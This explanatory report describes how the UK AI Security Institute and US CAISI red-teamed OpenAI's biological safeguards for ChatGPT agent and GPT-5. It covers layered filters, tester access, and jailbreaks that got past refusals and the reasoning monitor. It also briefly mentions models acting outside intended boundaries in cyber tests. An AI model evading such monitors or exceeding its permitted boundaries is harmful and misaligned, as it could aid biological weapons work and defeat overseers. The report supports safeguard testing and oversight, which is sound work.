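# How the US CAISI and UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

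## The institutes, the two releases and the safeguards under test

Between May and September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested the safeguards meant to stop two new OpenAI products, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, from helping people make biological weapons. They did this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. UK AISI did the longer and deeper part of the biological work. From May onward, its staff attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found, and they attacked again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent on July 17 and GPT-5 on August 7. CAISI had early access to both products and helped test their safeguards. In July it also worked with OpenAI on a separate security test of ChatGPT agent, which concerned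 the hijacking of a user's session. OpenAI describes both the biological and the security testing in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and says UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Biological safeguards are all the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous biological help: its training, automated monitoring, and account bans. A safeguard test measures how hard it is for a user to get dangerous knowledge out of a model that may have it. A capability test measures how much dangerous help the model could give without safeguards, and testers often run it on a helpful-only model, a version with the trained refusals removed. The institutes did some of both on GPT-5.

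### Two institutes that could not compel anyone

The UK government launched its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its home page. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that day's press release, listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study, followed by cyberattacks and by crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

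People disagreed about how much the institute's remit had changed. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the new remit as a significant departure from the 2023 mandate. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. The disagreement matters little for a test of biological safeguards, since biological weapons clearly fall within the narrower remit.

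In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave two reasons for its work on safeguards. It wants to improve governments' understanding of AI risks and to help the leading developers make their systems more secure. The second aim explains why UK AISI gave OpenAI its findings to fix and then attacked the repaired version, instead of grading the product only once.

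CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. It was still the US AI Safety Institute when UK AISI began its attacks in May. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. Its tasks included signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, emphasizing "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Much of the remaining mandate concerns international competition: assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, and opposing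 foreign regulation of American technology.

Lutnick presented the reform as ending censorship and regulation that earlier officials had justified on national security grounds. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. But CAISI's mandate still included biosecurity, which covered this kind of test.

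CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). These figures are from late 2026, but a similar gap at the time of the tests may partly explain why UK AISI did most of the biological work.

Neither institute could compel OpenAI to do anything. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). CAISI had no statute of its own in 2025, and a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law only the following summer, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center now has a third name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists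 voluntary agreements as its way of working with developers. The testers therefore needed OpenAI's consent for all their access, and OpenAI decided whether to release either product.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies in text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product combined the research functions of deep research with the remote web browser of Operator, both earlier OpenAI products. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests.) ChatGPT agent also had a terminal for running code, with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. Each tool adds a route to guard, because text can enter or leave the system through it.

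GPT-5 is a group of models behind a router, which sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the monitoring described below covers all the traffic of gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Unlike ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 was also available through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build a model into their own software. When a suspicious request arrives through the API, it is harder for OpenAI to tell whether it comes from the company or from one of the company's customers.

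As a precaution, OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, a model at this level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm and must have extra safeguards. OpenAI wrote in both system cards that it had no definitive evidence that the models had reached this level.

### Three classes of biological content

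All the safeguards use one classification of biological content, which OpenAI drew up to train its models and run its monitors. It has three main classes.

Biological weaponization covers help that is part of real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use. OpenAI's published examples include a request for help evading the screening of DNA synthesis orders. High-risk dual use covers any help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, propagating, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. "Dual use" means that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, and OpenAI acknowledges that this class includes work on vaccines and therapies. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations and conceptual overviews, which would not directly enable anyone to run laboratory experiments, do computer-based design work or acquire materials.

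OpenAI trained the models to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. They may still explain the science in general terms.

Whether a dual-use answer is high-risk or low-risk depends much more on how detailed and usable it is than on its subject, so two answers about the same virus can fall into different categories. A list of forbidden words would therefore be nearly useless, and the safeguards need to assess the content of each answer. Experts do not fully agree on where the border lies, and OpenAI acknowledges that its policy sometimes conflicts with expert assessments. It reports that it leans toward refusing too much, which hinders some working scientists. For them, OpenAI was building a trusted-access program that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefense detailed dual-use answers while still blocking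 help with weaponization.

The classification also determined what the government tests covered. UK AISI red-teamed the safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI's policies define it, so an attack succeeded if it extracted material that OpenAI prohibited. Testing the filters could not show whether OpenAI had prohibited the right things.

### How the safeguards work, layer by layer

The innermost layer is the model's own trained behavior. Developers traditionally trained models either to help fully with a request or to refuse outright. OpenAI says this approach is brittle when a user hides the purpose of a question. The model can miss a well-disguised bad intention and then answer in full. For GPT-5, the company introduced safe completions, a form of training that focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intention behind the question. The model learns to be as helpful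 as it can within the safety policy, so a question about a dangerous pathogen may get a general explanation regardless of who asks or why. In principle, a cover story then helps an attacker less, because the limit on detail no longer depends on the user's apparent intention.

In addition to training the model, OpenAI placed two automated filters around it, which run on all the traffic of ChatGPT agent and the two GPT-5 thinking models. The first, the topical classifier, is a fast model that decides whether a piece of text is about biology. Only text about biology goes on to the second filter, the reasoning monitor, which the GPT-5 system card also calls the generation monitor. This slower reasoning model determines which class of the taxonomy a response falls into, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. Like other reasoning models, the monitor writes out a chain of thought, the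 text in which it works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI let UK AISI read it.

Using two stages makes it practical to check every conversation, since most have nothing to do with biology and need only the quick first check. But the reasoning monitor never checks anything the topical classifier misses, so OpenAI tuned the filters to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless answers.

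In each turn of a conversation with ChatGPT agent, the filters scan the user's message, any calls the agent makes to external tools, and the final output. They may therefore catch a dangerous exchange at one point even if it looks harmless at another. OpenAI did identify a gap. Forbidden material could appear briefly in a summary of the model's chain of thought, or in the running display of the agent's actions, even when the system went on to block the final answer. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to contain enough usable detail to do harm.

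Account enforcement, the outermost layer, deals with the person behind the requests. OpenAI scans conversations for signs that a user is seeking dangerous biological help. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, examine the cases, and the company bans users it judges to be trying to create a biological threat. It also looks for banned users who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. Enforcement is slower than the filters and may come too late to stop a particular answer, but it limits how long anyone can keep trying.

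OpenAI could not see the individual end users behind API requests, so it added a field called safety_identifier that developers can use to mark which requests come from which user. If OpenAI detects malicious use by one of them, it can hold back the model's output until the monitor has cleared it, interrupt an answer partway through, or reject all further requests from that person, without cutting off the developer. A developer may lose access if its service keeps producing requests for harmful biological information and it declines to use the field. OpenAI screens output for biological danger even for customers whose agreements provide that it keeps no copies of what the model writes.

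OpenAI made two claims about what these layers should achieve, which can serve as the standard for the tests. The robustness claim is that, with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes OpenAI has identified. The enforcement claim is that if dangerous help does get through, OpenAI will detect the misuse and respond before it leads to severe harm. (A further claim, about theft of the helpful-only model, is a matter of computer security.) UK AISI's attacks on the model and its filters mainly test the robustness claim. They give only indirect evidence about enforcement, because OpenAI turned off account bans for the British testers.

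GPT-5 used the same classifier and monitor models as ChatGPT agent, so a weakness found in the filters before ChatGPT agent's July release was likely to matter for GPT-5's August release too, and one fix could work for both. OpenAI described UK AISI's work as continuing work on one set of safeguards, not tied to any single launch.

### Why the universal jailbreak matters most

A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to produce something it should withhold. Many jailbreaks work on only one question, or one phrasing of it. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. OpenAI applied this definition in its bug bounty, a program that invites selected outside researchers to report flaws. A researcher has to get through a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy.

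OpenAI concentrates on this failure because of its threat model, which describes who might misuse its models and how. The company developed it with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including people from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The threat model has two main pathways. In one, novices get enough help to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it, the danger that defines High capability. In the other, experts get direct help with creating, modifying and deploying known threats.

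The specialists then mapped the stages an attacker would have to go through to obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, and attached dozens of tactics and techniques to them. OpenAI labeled a step critical if an attacker who failed at it would give up or lose a great deal of time, the step recurred across different kinds of attacker, and AI could give central help with it. The company concluded from this exercise that an attacker would have to keep using and probing the model for weeks or months.

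A narrow jailbreak is therefore of little use to an attacker, because it yields one answer in a project that needs many, including answers to problems the attacker cannot foresee. Each new question would need a new trick, and the failed attempts would raise flags that lead to review and a ban. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker takes on the effort and risk of finding a method only once, and can then ask question after question for as long as it keeps working. OpenAI accordingly described preventing universal jailbreaks as "the core area of focus" of its biological safeguards.

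A jailbreak can work on many questions without getting past every layer of safeguards. A method may overcome the model's trained refusals on every biological question but still trigger the reasoning monitor each time, so the user sees nothing and the account accumulates flags. UK AISI found several methods that overcame GPT-5's refusals but not the monitor. The worst case is a universal jailbreak that also evades both filters.

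The argument depends on the estimate of weeks or months, and the ChatGPT agent system card contains evidence on both sides. Seven outside experts who tried a helpful-only version of the agent found that it still made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months and thousands of dollars. They thought the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. That supports OpenAI's picture. However, SecureBio's virologists reported that they could stack tasks better than with earlier models and get background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single interaction. If a model can deliver more in one sitting, an attacker needs fewer sittings, and making each one difficult provides less protection.

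The argument also applies better to novices than to experts. A trained person who lacks one piece of knowledge might need only a few answers, so a narrow jailbreak could be enough. Another attacker might use no jailbreak and combine individually harmless answers into something dangerous. OpenAI rated the risk of this second approach as low, based on an experiment with novices. It also wrote that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and that it would revisit them as conditions change. The focus on universal jailbreaks is reasonable for the novice pathway, which sets the High threshold, but a good result against them would be weaker evidence of protection against a skilled attacker who needs only a few answers.

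### Timeline, May to September 2025

UK AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week, with no fixed schedule, from May until the release of GPT-5. OpenAI published its account on September 12, after the release. NIST followed with official confirmation in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice that also recorded President Trump's instruction to CAISI to work with American developers on AI security.

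| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | UK AISI begins red-teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards. |
| May to July | UK AISI and OpenAI go through four rounds of attack and repair before the release of ChatGPT agent. The early tests use o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier version of the safeguards. |
| June 3 | The US Department of Commerce announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI. |
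| July | CAISI and OpenAI work together on the security of ChatGPT agent. CAISI has early access and later attacks the released product. |
| July 17 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent with its system card, the first release it treats as High capability in biology. |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 with its system card. Both institutes have had early access to gpt-5-thinking. |
| September 12 | OpenAI publishes its account of the work with CAISI and UK AISI. |
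| September 25 | NIST publishes its notice on CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. |

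## Agreeing what the testers may see and do

Neither institute could demand access, so each had to agree with OpenAI on what its testers could see and do. OpenAI has published a fairly full list of what it gave UK AISI, a much shorter account of what it gave CAISI, and almost nothing about the terms of either agreement.

### The agreements

CAISI's access goes back to a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced it on August 29, 2024, along with a similar agreement with Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, working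 closely with its British counterpart. The announcement mentioned access to models, but not to prototype filters or internal policies, which matter a great deal in a test of safeguards.

In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had early access to gpt-5-thinking under a "newly signed, updated agreement" that provided for scientific collaboration and for evaluations before and after deployment. OpenAI did not say when the agreement was signed and disclosed no other terms, including whether CAISI could publish a finding without the company's approval. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, mentioned that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated". It did not say when, so it may have been referring to this agreement.

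Even less is public about the British arrangement. Both OpenAI and UK AISI call it voluntary, and neither has described its terms. On July 21, four days after the release of ChatGPT agent, UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, published a general agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of it concerns data centers and the use of AI in public services, but one section says that the two sides may expand the "existing partnership" between OpenAI and UK AISI, for example by sharing more technical information and developing safeguards together. The testing had begun in May, so it must have been based on an earlier understanding. The memorandum is not legally binding, but it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which allows for a separate contract on matters such as confidentiality. Asked in a parliamentary question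 in January 2026 whether UK AISI had early access to the latest models of OpenAI and three other companies, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI has disclosed more about its contracts with private testers, publishing excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). These testers sign non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and the contract terms are confidential. OpenAI lists its work with the two governments separately, so there is no basis for assuming that the same clauses bind the governments. But the excerpts show which questions to ask about the government agreements, above all whether OpenAI can veto a report.

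Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can also refuse access. Anthropic reportedly withheld a new model from UK AISI in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### What UK AISI received

UK AISI had already set out what it thought a good test required in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. It asked developers for a helpful-only version of each model alongside the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the tester's own examples. It also wanted regular technical discussions and protections for its tests, such as a guarantee that the company would not log them. OpenAI's 2025 list covers the helpful-only models, turning off safeguards and the discussions. It also includes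 the internal misuse policy and the monitors' chains of thought, which UK AISI had not asked for in 2024. It does not mention fine-tuning or logging.

**Safeguard prototypes.** Testers with prototypes of the safeguards can find weaknesses while the developer still has time to retrain a filter or change the product. Ordinary users can find them only after release, when everyone else can exploit them too. The early tests on o3 resemble an option that UK AISI considered in 2024, which was to do most of the testing on a "proxy" model that is available early and is similar enough to the one due for release. UK AISI said that how similar the proxy must be was an open scientific question. The substitution seems to have worked reasonably well here, since the universal attacks from this period also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Tests on prototypes could still have missed a weakness that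 OpenAI introduced in its last changes before launch.

Working on prototypes also gave the testers more time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days instead of weeks. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards lasted about three months, although neither side has said how many people worked on it or for how many hours.

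**Helpful-only models.** When an ordinary model gives a vague answer to a dangerous question, the user cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its training has suppressed the answer. A helpful-only version shows which it is. It also lets testers generate forbidden text and see whether the monitor catches it, without first having to defeat the model's trained refusals. Some jailbreaks produce an answer but make it worse, and comparing it with the helpful-only answer shows how much worse. OpenAI later reported that several of UK AISI's jailbreaks left GPT-5's capabilities intact. Judging that requires a comparison of this kind, though OpenAI did not explain how the testers made the judgment. OpenAI described these models as having "certain guardrails removed", so others may have remained.

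The published classification describes each class of content in a sentence or two. The internal policy on biological misuse presumably defines the border between high-risk and low-risk answers in much more detail. A tester who has the policy can tell whether a fairly detailed answer about a virus is a failure of the safeguards or an answer OpenAI allows, which an outsider cannot know. The tester can also concentrate on cases near the border, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes, and notice when the monitor applies the policy wrongly or, in principle, when the policy itself is wrong.

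**The monitors' chains of thought.** A user whose answer disappears learns only that something blocked it. The monitor's chain of thought may show a tester which feature of the attack it detected, or that it nearly let the attack through. The tester can then change that feature and try again, while an outsider would have to guess. Of the kinds of access on the list, this one probably saves the most time and is the one a real attacker is least likely to have. Reading the chain of thought of the model under attack serves a different purpose, which is to help testers distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability.

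**Switching off mitigations and bans.** When every layer is running, testers can tell from a blocked attack that at least one layer worked, but they learn little about the others. If the model's training makes it refuse nine attacks in ten, only one in ten produces a dangerous answer for the monitor to judge. Testers then need about ten times as many attempts to measure how well the monitor works as they would with refusals switched off. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) recommends, for practical reasons, testing the components separately and then combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Combining the results requires care, because a disguise that fools the monitor may also confuse the model and make its answer worse. UK AISI therefore tested the complete product as well.

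Testers who send hundreds of dangerous requests would soon be banned and would spend their time opening new accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the paper behind UK AISI's recommendation, therefore leaves bans out of the main test and tests them separately, with a different red team. Experts then adjust the result for illegal ways around a ban that the testers could not try.

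OpenAI called all this "in-depth access". On the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, most of it is still black-box access, in which the tester sends text to the system and reads what comes back. They include helpful-only models and the ability to disable classifiers in this category. Seeing the filters' own responses counts as grey-box access. White-box access would include the model's internal activations and gradients, which are numbers that show how it processes a prompt and how a small change would alter the result. OpenAI does not mention giving UK AISI any of these. This matters somewhat because black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks. UK AISI was better supplied with information, since it also had details of how the safeguards were designed.

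### What CAISI received, and what Anthropic gave both

OpenAI described CAISI's access to the biological safeguards in a few sentences. In the ChatGPT agent system card, it wrote that CAISI and UK AISI both had early access to prototypes and attacked its models and monitors with "specific queries provided by OpenAI" about biological risks. It named only UK AISI as having the policy text and the monitors' chains of thought. OpenAI also said that both institutes tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as its safeguards.

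It is therefore unknown whether CAISI used a helpful-only model in this work, saw any internal documents, or had bans switched off. No one has said how long it spent on the biological safeguards or whether it found weaknesses of its own. This does not prove that CAISI had less access. NIST said in 2026 that developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this was a general statement made months later. CAISI might also have learned things from its British colleagues. The two institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, and NIST described the 2025 evaluations as completed in partnership with UK AISI. It is not public whether the partnership extended to OpenAI's confidential material.

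Anthropic worked with both institutes in the same period and published its own account on September 12, the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It mostly refers to "government red-teamers" without distinguishing between the institutes, so it does not show whether they had equal access either.

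| | OpenAI to UK AISI | OpenAI to CAISI | Anthropic to government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models without refusals | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with versions ranging from unprotected to fully guarded |
| Content policy | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |
| Safeguard design | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with known vulnerabilities and internal safeguards reports |
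| View into the filters | Monitors' chains of thought | Not stated | Classifier scores in real time |
| Account bans switched off | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

The two companies gave broadly similar access, and differed mainly in that OpenAI let testers read its filter's chain of thought, while Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores. A person can read the reasons in a chain of thought and act on them. A score shows whether the last change to an attack made it more or less suspicious, which suits a program that makes thousands of small changes. Anthropic's testers built automated systems of this kind, and used one to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. They also found that hidden instructions and various disguises could get past early classifiers. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class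 of weakness.

Anthropic concluded that deeper access lets testers focus on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". That is plausible, but neither company published a comparison with a team that had less access.

### Deep access or a realistic test

A safeguard test can aim to find as many flaws as possible or to estimate how far a real attacker would get. Giving testers more information helps them find flaws but makes the estimate less reliable. OpenAI acknowledged that real attackers would not have UK AISI's non-public tools and information or its freedom from bans, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. If UK AISI needed a week to find an attack, an outsider might need months, or might never find it. A test limited to an outsider's access measures that difficulty more directly, but testers spend many hours on guesswork and are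 likely to miss more flaws.

If testers have deep access and still fail to break the safeguards, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. If experts who can read the monitor's reasoning find no way past it, a less informed attacker probably won't either, unless they have far more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that, in tests of dangerous capabilities, confidence that evaluators have missed nothing is easier to justify if they have means that malicious actors lack. The argument fails if attackers obtain the same means, for instance by stealing the model.

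When the experts do succeed, the result is harder to interpret. Their special access helped them find the attack, but it may work for anyone who copies it, even without that access. How much the developer should worry therefore depends partly on whether others could find the attack and share it, and on how quickly the developer would notice.

Similarly, with the bans switched off, UK AISI's work can show how many flags an attack triggers, but not how soon a ban would have followed or whether the attacker could have carried on from other accounts.

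Draft guidance from CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had suggested a way to get some of the benefits of both kinds of test. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says that red teams should have at least as much information as an attacker, and that extra access can make up for less time or fewer resources. It also advises developers to find the minimum access the red team needs to reach its goal, and to record the access it had. OpenAI and UK AISI could have applied this advice by asking a new team, with ordinary accounts that could be banned, to find an attack equivalent to one found using the monitor's chain of thought. They have not reported doing this. OpenAI did commission tests closer to an outsider's position. In one, 19 people with doctorates in biological fields attacked gpt-5-thinking through the API for ten days, although they could share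 discoveries with each other.

Deep access also creates security risks. A list of working attacks would be valuable to an attacker if it leaked, and a tester who works with several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues point out. UK AISI was studying the safeguards of two competitors in the same months. It said in 2024 that it limited information to named groups of staff and used code names for companies and individual tests. Testing with lowered safeguards can also be dangerous in itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside the intended boundaries during cyber tests at two outside partners, partly because of how the tests were set up.

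Deep access was the better choice for UK AISI's work between May and August, because OpenAI was still changing the safeguards and could fix each flaw the testers found. How long an outsider would have taken to find the same flaw is more relevant to the decision to release a product, which depends on what attackers could achieve against the finished system.

### When the developer supplies the questions

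A developer has good reasons to provide the test queries. A fixed set makes successive rounds of testing comparable and spares the testers from inventing dangerous questions. It also allows a practical definition of a universal jailbreak as one that works across the set. The U.S. AI Safety Institute itself recommends giving a red team a clearly defined task and a measure of success.

The drawback is that the results then depend on how well OpenAI chose the questions. If an attack gets answers to all of them, the safeguards have failed, whoever wrote the questions. If every attack fails, the safeguards may still be weak on subjects that OpenAI did not think to include, which are likely to be the ones it also overlooked when it built the filters. The developer could also train the filters on the test itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore bars developers from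 training on the red team's queries except to patch the vulnerabilities the team finds. OpenAI has not said whether it followed such a rule, how many queries it supplied, or whether the institutes added their own. UK AISI's team included biosecurity specialists, who could have written some.

The same problem arises when someone has to judge whether an answer counts as misuse. In a separate exercise on ChatGPT agent, testers recruited by OpenAI made 16 submissions that scored above the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI said that it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it did not say how many submissions fell into each group. Some of the decisions to allow content may have been right, since a scoring guide can be too strict. But a company that both sets the policy and judges the difficult cases can reduce the number of recorded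 failures without changing its safeguards.

UK AISI argued in 2024 that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are independent, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". It gave up part of that independence when it tested against OpenAI's definition. The institutes would have restored some of it if they had written a second set of questions and kept them from OpenAI until the end, or if they had scored each answer twice, once against OpenAI's policy and once against their own view of what would help an attacker. Governments are well placed to form such a view because they know things about biological threats that a company does not.

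## Searching for universal jailbreaks before each launch

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, government testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. Before the release of GPT-5, UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals, one of which also got past every other layer of safeguards. OpenAI described the two sets of results in different terms, so the counts of seven and one are not directly comparable.

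### Model-level and end-to-end jailbreaks

A model-level jailbreak gets the model to write something it was trained to refuse. If the reasoning monitor then catches the answer, the attacker gets only a blocked reply and another flag on the account.

To get anything usable, an attacker needs an end-to-end jailbreak, which gets the forbidden content through the whole system and onto the user's screen. The model has to write the answer, and the filters have to let it through every time they scan the conversation. The filters can let it through because the topical classifier doesn't flag the text as biology, or because the reasoning monitor classifies dangerous text as harmless.

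An attacker cannot always build a universal jailbreak by combining a trick that works on the model with another that works on the monitor, because the two may interfere with each other. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested GPT-5 and found a possible way around the monitoring, but OpenAI reported that this method made the model's answers substantially worse. To help the persistent novice in OpenAI's threat model, a jailbreak would have to work on many different questions and produce accurate answers that reach the user.

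Model-level jailbreaks still matter because they leave only the filters to stop an attacker from getting a full answer. Any later flaw in the monitor immediately becomes an end-to-end failure.

### Expertise and methods

UK AISI's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The search needed both because someone skilled at manipulating models may count a fluent laboratory procedure with a fatal mistake as a success, while a biologist who can spot the mistake may not know how to get the model to answer.

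The testers found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems both by hand and with automated techniques. In manual red-teaming, a person tries an attack, guesses from the response why it failed, and tries another. This is slow, but it can lead to a new kind of attack. An automated search can try far more variations, though it usually needs some signal that one variation came closer to working than the last.

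UK AISI also used its knowledge of the system's design. Testers who know what each filter scans and when can look for text that no filter scans. UK AISI found faults of this kind in the product's configuration that could let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. An attacker who exploits them does not have to fool the monitor, so they are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. Tests of the monitor alone would not have exposed these faults, and OpenAI said that the tests of the complete product were especially useful.

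The search covered everything from single model responses to the finished product. As results came in, OpenAI built configurations that let UK AISI examine particular weaknesses more closely. Neither side has described the attacks themselves, because others could copy them.

### Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent

The four rounds of attack and repair before ChatGPT agent's release began with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI says the agent's model is in the same family as o3, so an attack that worked on one had a fair chance of working on the other. If the rounds were evenly spaced between May and the July launch, each lasted about two or three weeks.

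Over the four rounds, the testers identified seven universal attacks that were "later reproducible" in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the system card. The count excludes any attacks that worked on o3 but failed on the agent, and OpenAI did not say how many of those the testers found, if any. Testing on o3 also could not reveal attacks that depend on tools only the agent had.

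OpenAI did not say which layers each of the seven attacks defeated. The testers attacked both the models and the monitors, and the attacks worked in early versions of the product, which suggests that at least some defeated every layer. But a method that reliably overcame the agent's refusals and was then blocked by the monitor might also have counted as "reproducible".

OpenAI did not say how much the seven attacks had in common. If they were variations on one idea, they may have exposed a single weakness that one good repair could fix. If they were unrelated, the early safeguards had many weaknesses, and the testers had probably not found them all. OpenAI also did not say how many of its test questions an attack had to answer to count as universal.

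It is also unclear who found the seven attacks. In the system card, OpenAI named both institutes, described UK AISI's additional access, and then wrote that "they" had identified the attacks, which could mean both institutes or only UK AISI. OpenAI ended the passage by praising the thoroughness of UK AISI's investigations and did not mention CAISI again. In its September account, OpenAI credited UK AISI with the biological red-teaming and described CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent as a security test. UK AISI therefore probably found most or all of the seven, but CAISI may have contributed.

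Other outside testers also attacked the agent before its release. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure.

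FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, a much milder result than UK AISI's seven universal attacks. UK AISI had more time and could read the monitors' reasoning, which probably explains some of the difference. FAR.AI may also have tested a later version, after OpenAI had fixed some of the vulnerabilities, but OpenAI did not give precise enough dates for the two efforts to confirm this.

### The GPT-5 jailbreaks

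OpenAI credited UK AISI's safeguards team with finding multiple model-level jailbreaks that overcame the built-in refusals of gpt-5-thinking "without degradation of model capabilities". The reasoning monitor then flagged the resulting content.

These jailbreaks did not make GPT-5's answers worse, so an attacker who used one would have received the model's full ability if the monitor had not been there. When a jailbreak does degrade the answers, defenders keep a little protection even after the model fails to refuse.

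They also show that a skilled team could still find ways around GPT-5's training on safe completions, although the training made the model safer on average. On a set of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, gpt-5-thinking gave a safe answer 92 percent of the time without help from the filters, compared with 83 percent for o3.

One of the jailbreaks evaded all the layers. OpenAI was still patching this jailbreak when it published the system card on launch day. It wrote that an ordinary user would have been flagged many times and eventually banned while developing the jailbreak.

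This jailbreak was probably one of the "universal attacks that evaded the full moderation stack" that OpenAI mentions in its September account, although the system card does not call it universal. The account says that, toward the end of the testing period, finding these attacks took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, which closely fits the jailbreak in the system card. OpenAI also introduced it as one of the jailbreaks that left the model's capabilities intact. If both readings are right, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that got past every layer without making the model's answers worse.

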